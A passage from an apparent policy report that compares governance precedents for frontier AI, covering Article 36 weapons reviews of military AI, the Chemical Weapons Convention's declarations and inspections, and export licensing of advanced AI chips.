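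Clear Vision suggests that bringing in other departments is not enough. Several of them took part in the White House assessment, which found the project lawful while it was under way. The State Department official's strict reading came up in the debate after the tests, when it could at most affect whether the CIA ran more of them. A Category 3 project at Homeland Security needs every member's signature. If the CIA had likewise needed that official's signature before building the model, the same objection could have stopped the work or sent the dispute to the president.

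## Legal reviews of new weapons and of military AI

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to conduct a *weapons legal review*, in which it checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, and more than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention does not require its parties to review their own research, so the governments that met in Washington in 2008 had each worked out their own procedure.

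### What Article 36 requires

A party must determine whether using the new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international rule that binds that party. The drafters left most of the key terms undefined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains each of them. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is the general way in which a force uses either, such as bombing from high altitude or sending out swarms of drones. A weapon that has been materially changed counts as new.

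The duty to review a weapon begins when a state studies it and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. An early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. If a government adapts police surveillance software for war, the duty begins when officials decide it has a military use.

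Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single defense official may do it, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but they must understand test results well enough to draw legal conclusions from them. Buchan doubts that a commander could do this for a complicated AI system, since the engineers who could explain it would be far away.

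The reviewer looks for a specific ban on the weapon and, if there is none, applies general rules like the prohibition on causing unnecessary suffering. The reviewer also considers human rights and environmental law, and judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Some lawyers would add a test based on the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience", from an old provision called the Martens Clause. This test would be a serious obstacle to machines that choose human targets, but Buchan thinks states have not accepted the clause as a separate test and that it only helps to interpret other rules.

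Article 36 is vague about what follows a negative finding. It obliges the state to reach a conclusion, but the ban on using the weapon comes from whichever rule the weapon would break. If the weapon has no lawful use, the state may not field it. Otherwise the reviewer attaches conditions, or engineers alter the design to make the unlawful uses impossible. Buchan, for example, would let a reviewer approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against empty buildings and vehicles but not against people. Article 36 does not require the state to publish the finding or show it to anyone abroad.

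### How many states comply

Researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. The figure is getting old, and some governments may conduct reviews without announcing them. But even twice that number would be less than a quarter of the protocol's parties, so most parties are probably ignoring a duty they accepted.

This poor record also bears on whether Article 36 binds states that never joined the protocol. Article 36 would bind them if it were customary international law, which arises when states widely follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. Supporters point to the large number of parties and to a similar provision in an 1868 declaration on explosive bullets. But few parties comply, and Israel and the United States, the only non-parties known to conduct reviews, do not accept that they have to. Israel calls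 reviews the best way for a state to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a customary duty. The United States has said expressly that Article 36 is not customary law.

Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions themselves, which oblige every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, a state can't do that without checking weapons before it fields them. This duty would not cover the earlier stages of research or require states to check weapons against rules from outside the law of war.

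American weapons reviews predate the protocol, and Pentagon policy requires them for every new or modified weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two Army officers, lists the questions the lawyers ask: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The National Security Law Division reviews Army weapons on behalf of the Army's judge advocate general. The lawyers may also recommend training or restrictions on use.

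So a country outside the treaty reviews weapons more regularly than most of the treaty's parties do. This supports Koh's view that habits and legal staff matter a great deal, but it also suggests that a treaty duty alone does little to create them, since defense ministries without weapons lawyers did not acquire any just because their governments ratified the protocol.

### Why so few cases are public

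Documented cases in which a legal review stopped a weapon are very rare. In one well-known case, campaigners and diplomats stopped a weapon after lawyers had found its use lawful. In 1988 lawyers for the US Army's judge advocate general concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against enemy troops, although the lasers might blind them. In 1995, after a campaign by the Red Cross and human rights groups, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind. The Pentagon adopted its own policy against such weapons and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics had singled out.

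The rarity is weak evidence that reviews fail, because governments usually keep the reviews secret. A reviewer's file may describe a weapon's weaknesses, and a critical opinion could help a foreign government or a plaintiff. The more common results of a review are also hard for outsiders to see. If a lawyer persuades engineers to change a fuse, the only record of the lawyer's role may be a classified memorandum.

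Some states have become more open about their procedures. Australia published a guide to its reviews in 2024, and France has suggested that governments exchange information and agree on best practices. Such exchanges would help other countries set up reviews, but would not show whether Australia or France had ever rejected a weapon.

### What AI changes

Much military AI does not fire weapons. In its war with Hamas, Israel used a program called Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters, another called Gospel to suggest buildings to attack, and a third called Where's Daddy? to track people to their homes. Human analysts checked the suggestions, and officers made the final decisions. Because the programs help select targets, Buchan still considers all three to be means of warfare that a party to the protocol must review. He would exclude software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

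The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. A 1979 Army regulation limited weapon systems to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect", which would not cover a program like Lavender. Pentagon acquisition rules do require information systems to comply with treaties and the law of war, so lawyers may still review such software under those rules. The narrow definition is convenient, but a program that wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter can be as dangerous to that person as a faulty missile, particularly if the analyst has little time to check.

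AI also takes over judgments that reviewers used to leave to commanders. A lawyer reviewing a rifle does not have to consider whether a particular target is a civilian, because the person firing it chooses the target. Nor does the lawyer have to assess proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both assessments depend on the situation, and an autonomous weapon has to carry out at least part of them after its operator has stopped giving instructions.

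Damian Copeland, an Australian legal scholar, has proposed a *functional approach* to this problem. Reviewers list the tasks the machine would perform in place of a person, such as identifying a target or calling off an attack, and pick out those that the law of war regulates. For each of these tasks, they ask whether the machine and the people supervising it can together meet the legal standard. If they can't, the state must give the task back to a person or restrict the weapon to conditions in which it performs well enough. This makes the review much larger than a traditional one, since lawyers have to examine targeting law as well as the rules on weapons. One advantage is that they can focus on what the machine does instead of arguing over whether it counts as "autonomous".

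Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", meaning that the reviewer and the commander share the work. He imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed in the rain. The reviewer approves the vehicle and gives commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it performed well in tests. The commander, who knows the weather and the ground, decides whether those conditions hold that day.

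This is sensible for a vehicle that stays near its unit. It is less sensible for a weapon that flies for hours after launch, because the weather can change when nobody can consult the checklist. Copeland's method handles that case better because reviewers would ask whether the weapon can recognize that it has left its approved conditions and then stop.

The evidence given to reviewers may also be unreliable. Developers of neural networks cannot always explain why a system behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement", as Buchan puts it. The training data may be unrepresentative, and an enemy may disguise a school bus to look like an army transport. A system that keeps learning in service can drift from the version engineers tested. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the lawyers that a system is predictable and secure. If they cannot, he would limit it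 to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and if those limits proved inadequate, the state could not field it.

### A model retrained after approval

Copeland and his coauthors, like the Australian guide, call for review to continue throughout a weapon's life. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Retraining is hard to classify under his test because it can change which objects a weapon attacks without changing the weapon's purpose.

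The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed in May 2025, in which an enemy put tires on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognized them. In a war like Ukraine's, soldiers might want a software update within hours. Under Army rules, a modification voids the earlier legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The two officers note that the Army still has to decide when retraining voids the opinion.

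Suppose the weapon is a drone that searches for tanks, and its original approval covers open country in daylight. Engineers add pictures of tire-covered tanks to the training data. The new model recognizes 90 percent of such tanks, up from 40 percent. But it now also mistakes tractors and trucks carrying tires for tanks, and its error rate on civilian vehicles has risen from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

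How much this matters depends on where the drone flies. In open country with 40 disguised tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, the new model would select, on average, 36 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, or one civilian vehicle for every 180 tanks. Near a town with five tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would select four or five tanks and ten civilian vehicles. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

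The drone is still intended for use against tanks, but it is now ten times as likely to select a given civilian vehicle. That change in its anticipated effects should trigger a new review. So should adding a new kind of target, extending the drone's use to towns or bad weather, or giving the operator less time to cancel an attack. If retraining did none of these things and tests found no increase in errors, a lawyer could confirm the original approval in a short note.

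The lawyer would need the old and new models' results on the same test images, with separate figures for tanks, tractors, buses, ambulances and other vehicles the drone is likely to meet. The results should also be broken down by light, weather and angle of view. Engineers must have kept the test images out of the training data, or the model may score well only because it has memorized them. The lawyer would also want trials with the decoys the enemy is using now, and a demonstration that the operator can still stop an attack in time.

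The number of trials also matters. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the drone mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a tank therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Three thousand frames from one film of one ambulance would not be enough, because they are nearly the same trial repeated. An army could run these tests overnight if it already had a good library of images, but it will probably skip them if it has to start collecting images after the enemy changes tactics.

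Even then, the law of war sets no acceptable error rate. The lawyer has to compare the model with the version already approved, and perhaps with human crews, and judge whether commanders can use it lawfully. In this example, a reasonable lawyer could approve the update for open country, forbid its use near towns, and require an operator to confirm any target that appears to be carrying tires. With these constraints, the drone would find noticeably fewer tanks.

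The two officers call the Army's central office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with battlefield changes. They suggest letting lawyers in the field make preliminary reviews, or having the central office approve a basic system and the regional command approve its modifications. The second idea would work well if the central office set the error limits beforehand. Without them, a lawyer on the commander's own staff would have to refuse an update that troops under fire were asking for.

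### The American directive and the Geneva conference

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The latest version that is clearly public is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that this does not require a person to approve each attack, despite a common belief that it does.

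The directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary legal review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review but not the legal one. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits.

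President Trump ordered an update on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and requires a reassessment every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The memorandum calls for testing and controllable systems, but it also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for putting AI into service faster, so the update could strengthen or weaken the reviews.

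CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition so that software which selects targets and directs drones counts as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The directive would then cover such software once it could attack without an operator, but would still exclude software like Lavender, which makes suggestions to people.

Congress may write the directive's review into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. A lawyer reviewing an update would want this evidence. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work under realistic conditions, but the administration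 had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Governments have made less progress on an international rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. They ended a review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports opposition from the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and from Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the technology. A campaign coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

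The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and leaves open whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

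Weapons reviewers will therefore still have no specific treaty rule on autonomous weapons for at least two more years. If existing law is enough, as Russia maintains, somebody has to apply it to each weapon before it is used, and most governments do not appear to have anyone doing that.

### A template for frontier AI

A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, might limit the computing power developers use for training or forbid models with certain abilities. Article 36 is a poor template for enforcing such limits because reviewers assess how a state expects to use a weapon in war, and almost any powerful model has lawful uses. A military could train a model to plan supply convoys and honestly pass the review, even if the model could also design a pathogen.

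If a treaty forbade training a model, a weapons review at the point of purchase would also come too late to prevent it. Directive 3000.09 does not cover science and technology research, and a company may finish training a model before any defense ministry thinks of buying it. Inspectors could measure computing power without asking what the model was for, so a limit on training would not have to depend on the judgments of purpose that caused so much trouble in biodefense.

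A further weakness is that states review their own weapons in secret. After nearly half a century, outsiders still can't establish how many parties to the protocol carry out reviews at all. Other governments have accepted this for conventional weapons, perhaps because a rival's unlawful bullet is a limited danger to them and often comes to light once soldiers use it. A state that feared a rival's AI program would have much less reason to accept an unpublished opinion by the rival's own lawyers.

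Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to check new weapons against *any* international rule that binds them, so defense ministries would automatically have to include a new AI treaty in their reviews. Negotiators would not need to add a provision for this. But the requirement would apply only to states that belong to both treaties, which at present excludes the United States, and only to systems that count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A general-purpose model that a military uses for research or translation would probably not qualify.

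Some of the procedure is still worth copying. An AI treaty could require a check at the planning stage, another after any material change, and an independent check by every buyer. The case of the retrained drone also suggests defining the triggers for a new review as measurable limits, agreed before anyone needs the update. But under an AI treaty, somebody outside the state developing the system would need access to the measurements.

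## Chemical Weapons Convention national authorities and industry declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives outsiders access to measurements from industry. Chemical companies report how much they make or use of certain substances, and their governments pass the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's international body in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit plants to check the figures. A *declaration* is a report of facilities, materials or activities that a treaty obliges a state to file. Each state designates a *national authority* to carry out the treaty at home and deal with the OPCW.

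### What Article VII requires

Article VII requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory, and its citizens anywhere, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. The party must back the ban with criminal penalties, designate a national authority and inform the OPCW of the measures it has taken. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires each party to regulate industry so that people make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes.

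The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that every party except Somalia had a national authority by July 31, 2025. Fewer parties, 166 of 193, had reported passing a law to carry out the convention, up from 142 in 2013. Only 130 had laws covering everything the OPCW expects of a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. Some states with plants to declare had not yet reported the further laws they need, such as those that let inspectors in.

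Governments supplied these figures. In 2025, 136 of them answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally kept the previous entries for the rest. Only nine of the 27 parties that had reported no law replied. Several governments admitted that they didn't have a complete picture of their legislation on the convention. The OPCW notes that other ministries may not tell the national authority when the rules change, and an authority that isn't told about new regulations is unlikely to learn of a secret laboratory.

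### What companies report

The convention groups the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. States must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

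| Chemicals | A site reports above this yearly amount | Routine inspection above this yearly amount | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for defense | Every declared site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the reporting amount | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
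| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes | 130 |

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection in about 80 countries, so an average site could expect a visit once in 25 years. Inspectors go to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites much more often than to ordinary chemical plants, so this average is misleading.

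The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it may not have the money for them. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. According to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), she also warned that operations could stop from January 1.

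### Thiodiglycol at a dye plant

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, so the Convention lists it in Schedule 2, with a reporting threshold of one tonne a year and an inspection threshold of ten tonnes.

Suppose a dye manufacturer in North Carolina began 2025 with two tonnes of a chemical in its tanks, bought 15 tonnes during the year and used 14. It should have had three tonnes left on December 31. Ordinary business records such as invoices, tank readings and batch sheets provide the evidence, and American rules require the company to keep them for five years.

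By the end of February 2026, the company had to declare to the Commerce Department what it had used and for what purpose. The United States then had until the end of March to file its national declaration with the OPCW. That declaration includes each plant above the threshold and national totals for production, use and trade. The company also has to report its plans for the coming year, so that inspectors can compare them with what it actually did.

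If the thiodiglycol came from Germany, the German declaration should show a matching export. But the two countries' figures often disagree, usually because governments count shipments differently. A mismatch is therefore worth asking about, but it is poor evidence of diversion.

Since the plant used more than ten tonnes, the OPCW may inspect it. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They follow the chemical from the delivery area through the reactors to storage and waste. They compare the records with the declaration and may take samples to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. If they found one tonne in the tanks where the records implied three, the company would have to account for the other two. It might have misread a gauge or forgotten to record a sale.

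The inspectors give their preliminary findings to the company and its government within 24 hours of finishing. Their final report, with any comments from the government, goes to the director-general within 30 days. If the two tonnes are still unexplained, the director-general asks the government for clarification. If that fails, the director-general informs the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department can take action against the company under American law.

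Someone who wanted to divert two tonnes from this plant would have to falsify several sets of records, including some that belong to other companies. But a plant that uses 900 kilograms a year files no declaration. The thresholds are suited to finding military stockpiles, and offer little protection against someone who needs only enough poison to kill a few people.

### Managed access

The dye company may worry that inspectors will learn its recipes. *Managed access* is a set of rules that lets inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. Britain tested these methods at its own military sites in the late 1980s, while governments were still negotiating the convention.

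The host may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. At a large site, it may ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. For example, inspectors can set their instrument to report only matches with the OPCW's library of relevant chemicals, so that it does not reveal the formula of a new dye. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. If it covers a reactor's control panel, it might let them examine the pipes and take a sample from the outlet.

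These rules matter most for challenge inspections, in which one party asks the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, declared or not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which studies the OPCW as a precedent for AI agreements, points out that the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Challenge inspections are the part of the system with the best chance of reaching a secret military program, but no government is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that asks may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Managed access also gives the host several days to prepare.

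### Where governments put the authority

In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, the Commerce Department deals with companies, and the Defense Department prepares the information on its own sites. Germany divides the work similarly. Its foreign ministry is the national authority, while an export control agency under the economy ministry collects declarations and accompanies inspectors. The diplomats hear other countries' complaints and the export officials know the companies, but the office answerable to the OPCW depends on other departments for nearly all its facts.

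Britain first made its trade ministry the national authority, and several government reorganizations have since moved the role to the department responsible for energy. Officials there can judge whether a plant's figures make sense, but chemical weapons are a very small part of their minister's work. Australia uses a small statutory office that also handles nuclear safeguards and reports to the foreign minister. The office issues permits to chemical plants and can concentrate on treaties, which makes it the best of these arrangements for expertise.

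India created its authority in 1997 in the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the ministries. The practical reason for having an authority was to collect data regularly from industrial units "scattered all over the country," according to a government document on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. A central office can more easily get answers from other ministries, including defense, although it still needs their chemists. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a joint meeting of ministries with local counterparts.

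These arrangements seem to work reasonably well for ordinary factories. Armed forces, such as Syria's, are a harder test. In October 2025, ten months after President Bashar al-Assad fell, Syria's new government told the OPCW that it had set up a new national authority. Weapons experts from the old regime had already reported 75 undeclared cylinders to the OPCW. The cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo and might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW advised the authority to secure them where they were.

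When inspectors reached the base on January 27, 2026, officials from the authority told them the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where. The next day, according to the OPCW, the Syrian side said the cylinders had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. The authority has promised to investigate. The cause may have been confusion rather than concealment, since the authority had just handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, but in either case it did not control what happened on the base.

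### The American delay

The convention required each original party to file its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, by May 29, 1997. The United States declared its chemical weapons on time but could not file its industry declarations, because no American law yet required companies to give the government the information.

Congress attached the bill to implement the convention to sanctions on companies that helped Iran build missiles, and President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. That October, Congress passed the implementing act without the sanctions, as part of a large spending law. Clinton did not assign responsibilities among the departments until June 1999, and the Commerce Department published its rules on December 30. The government filed the industry declarations in the spring of 2000, almost three years late, and inspections of American chemical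 companies began that May. During the delay, inspectors had been visiting the American companies' competitors in Europe and Japan.

The US State Department supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and the chemical industry had lobbied for it, but neither could require factories to file declarations until Congress passed implementing legislation.

The 1998 act also limits what inspectors can do. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives a state no such right. Nobody may send samples from an American site to a laboratory abroad, so the OPCW cannot use its network of foreign laboratories to check a disputed result. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, and for a challenge inspection a judge must find probable cause. The warrant rule follows from the American constitution, and the convention allows for such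 limits.

The first two limits are harder to justify. Samples can reveal trade secrets, but managed access already deals with that problem. The United States would certainly object if Russia passed a law allowing its president to turn inspectors away, so its own reading is self-serving. No US president has had to turn inspectors away under this power, because no government has requested a challenge inspection in the United States.

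### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists began developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked on security at the institute responsible, and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, disclosed the program in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992. Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov the following month and charged him with revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

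Governments finished negotiating the convention in the same month as the disclosure. Its schedules named the weapons agents that negotiators knew about and could discuss openly, and left out the new family. Russia joined in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, but no Novichok agents. Inspectors watched for years as Russia destroyed the declared weapons, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that it had finished. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain.

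The convention covers any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps as a weapon, so Russia should have declared any Novichok weapons it had, even though the schedules did not list the agents. The schedules mainly determine what companies report and what routine inspectors look for. An inspector at a Russian plant would have checked declared activities at a declared site, and the amounts used in assassinations are far too small to show up in a plant's records of chemicals produced and used. The same government that kept the program secret also wrote the declaration. Russia's national authority is now in its industry ministry, and it is not publicly known whether the officials who prepared the declarations had access to the program.

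Other governments had heard of the agents but seldom discussed them in The Hague. In a leaked 2009 message, the State Department told American diplomats to avoid the subject, apparently to keep information about the weapons from spreading. That caution was reasonable, but it deprived the OPCW of information. In 2013 its scientific advisers reported that they knew too little to comment on whether the agents existed.

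Russia denies having had such a program, but Britain said in 2018 that Russia had made and stored small quantities within the previous decade. If Britain is right, the secret work continued alongside the inspections. The United States had long doubted that Russia's declaration was complete, but it never asked for a challenge inspection.

In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on June 7, 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a closely related agent that was still not on the list. By July 2025, the OPCW knew of only 82 of the 193 parties that had put the change into effect domestically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not reported.

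Navalny survived the 2020 attack but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesize. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill people violates the convention, whatever the chemical's origin. He is correct, but his answer does not identify any new places to inspect.

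The OPCW has continued its inspections in Russia, and reported to its council in March 2026 that inspectors had recently visited a former weapons plant that now does permitted work. At the same session, Britain accused Russia of an undiminished "appetite to develop and deploy highly toxic chemicals" (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Both statements can be true, and Syria followed the same pattern under Assad. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad went on using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything he had declared.

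### Why industry reporting worked

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons program. Companies may be honest, or inspectors may miss the dishonest ones. The first explanation is more likely for most companies, because they have little to gain from cheating. A dye manufacturer, for example, earns its money from dyes, and a link to mustard gas could ruin it. We can therefore learn little from industry's good reporting record about what would happen if a powerful organization badly wanted to break the rules.

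Even honest companies need a system they can follow, and building one was easier because governments already knew most of the producers. A chemical plant is large, needs permits and buys its materials from other companies, and only a few firms in the world make thiodiglycol in quantity. When a form did not arrive, officials could write to the producer and ask why.

The quantities are also easy to measure, whereas reviewers of biodefense research have no comparable figure to check. A tonne of thiodiglycol is the same in every country, and an inspector can notice that two tonnes are missing without first deciding what the company intended.

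Criminal law gives company lawyers a reason to take the forms seriously. Under the American act, using a chemical weapon is punishable by up to life imprisonment, or by death if someone is killed. The civil fines were originally up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection and up to $5,000 for failing to keep or provide records. A large company could easily afford these, so fear of publicity probably matters more.

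Prosecutors have also used the act in ways that have little to do with arms control. They charged Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, with using a chemical weapon after she spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. She received a six-year sentence, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the act to cover such a local crime. The case shows that American prosecutors were ready to enforce the convention against a private citizen, which is much easier than enforcing it against a weapons laboratory.

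Trade restrictions probably had the greatest effect on companies' attitude to the treaty. Since April 2000, the convention has generally forbidden parties to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries need assurances about how the buyer will use them. Before the Senate voted in 1997, the American chemical industry's main association estimated that staying out of the convention could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales. It lobbied for ratification, even though its members would have to accept inspections.

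This pressure was strongest when large chemical exporters were still deciding whether to join. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, so the trade restrictions now put pressure on few countries. They also don't penalize a member that hides a weapons program. Russia is a party, so the convention's trade rules still allow its companies to buy thiodiglycol.

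## National export licensing under multilateral control regimes

Governments apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions to companies through export licenses. An official reviews each shipment and its buyer, and the goods may not leave until the official approves. Companies that export without approval can face criminal penalties. The same agencies license nuclear equipment, missile parts and computer chips, mostly under rules that four groups of supplier countries have agreed on.

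| Regime | Began | Participants | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 countries | Nuclear materials, reactors and related equipment |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Missiles, large drones and their parts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses |

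The four regimes operate without a treaty. Their members agree by consensus on lists of goods and on guidelines, and each government then writes the lists into its own law. In the European Union, a single regulation combines the lists and binds every member state. Regime members also tell each other when they refuse a licence. In the Australia Group, a government that wants to approve a sale another member has refused must consult that member first, which makes it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another country. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the government need only give notice after approving the sale.

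The control regimes are political understandings, so a member that ignores them breaks no international law. When Russia shipped uranium fuel to an Indian power station in 2001, nearly all the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group thought this contradicted the group's guidelines, but the group had no penalty to impose.

Wassenaar is in the worst condition of the four. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has violated the arrangement by blocking updates to its control lists. Every member has a veto, so blocking is hardly a violation, but it has much the same effect. The United States, Britain, Japan and others still coordinate, but increasingly without Russia. Since 2024 they have put matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment into their national laws without waiting for Wassenaar, and in September 2025 the European Commission added similar items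 to the EU list.

The United States imposed its export limits on advanced AI chips on its own in October 2022, not under a Wassenaar rule. The limits show how a licensing agency works, but the agency is applying national policy, which can change very quickly.

### One application for advanced chips

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to an internet company in China. It first has to classify the chip under the American control list, which uses total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The list's main entry for advanced chips begins at 4,800, so the seller needs a license.

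The exporter applies for a license electronically through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the buyer, the end user and the purpose. Until January 2026, officials presumed that they would deny applications for certain advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that policy. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that officials now judge each application separately if the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers have enough supply, that a third party in the United States has tested the chips, and that the buyer screens its customers and guards against misuse through remote access.

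An executive order from 1995 sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to refer a complete application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make recommendations. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency operating committee decides within 14 days. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal is to a cabinet-level board and the last is to the president. Each must be filed within five days, and the board also has 11 days to act. The steps add up to 90 days, but the clock stops while officials wait for the applicant's answers or for a check abroad.

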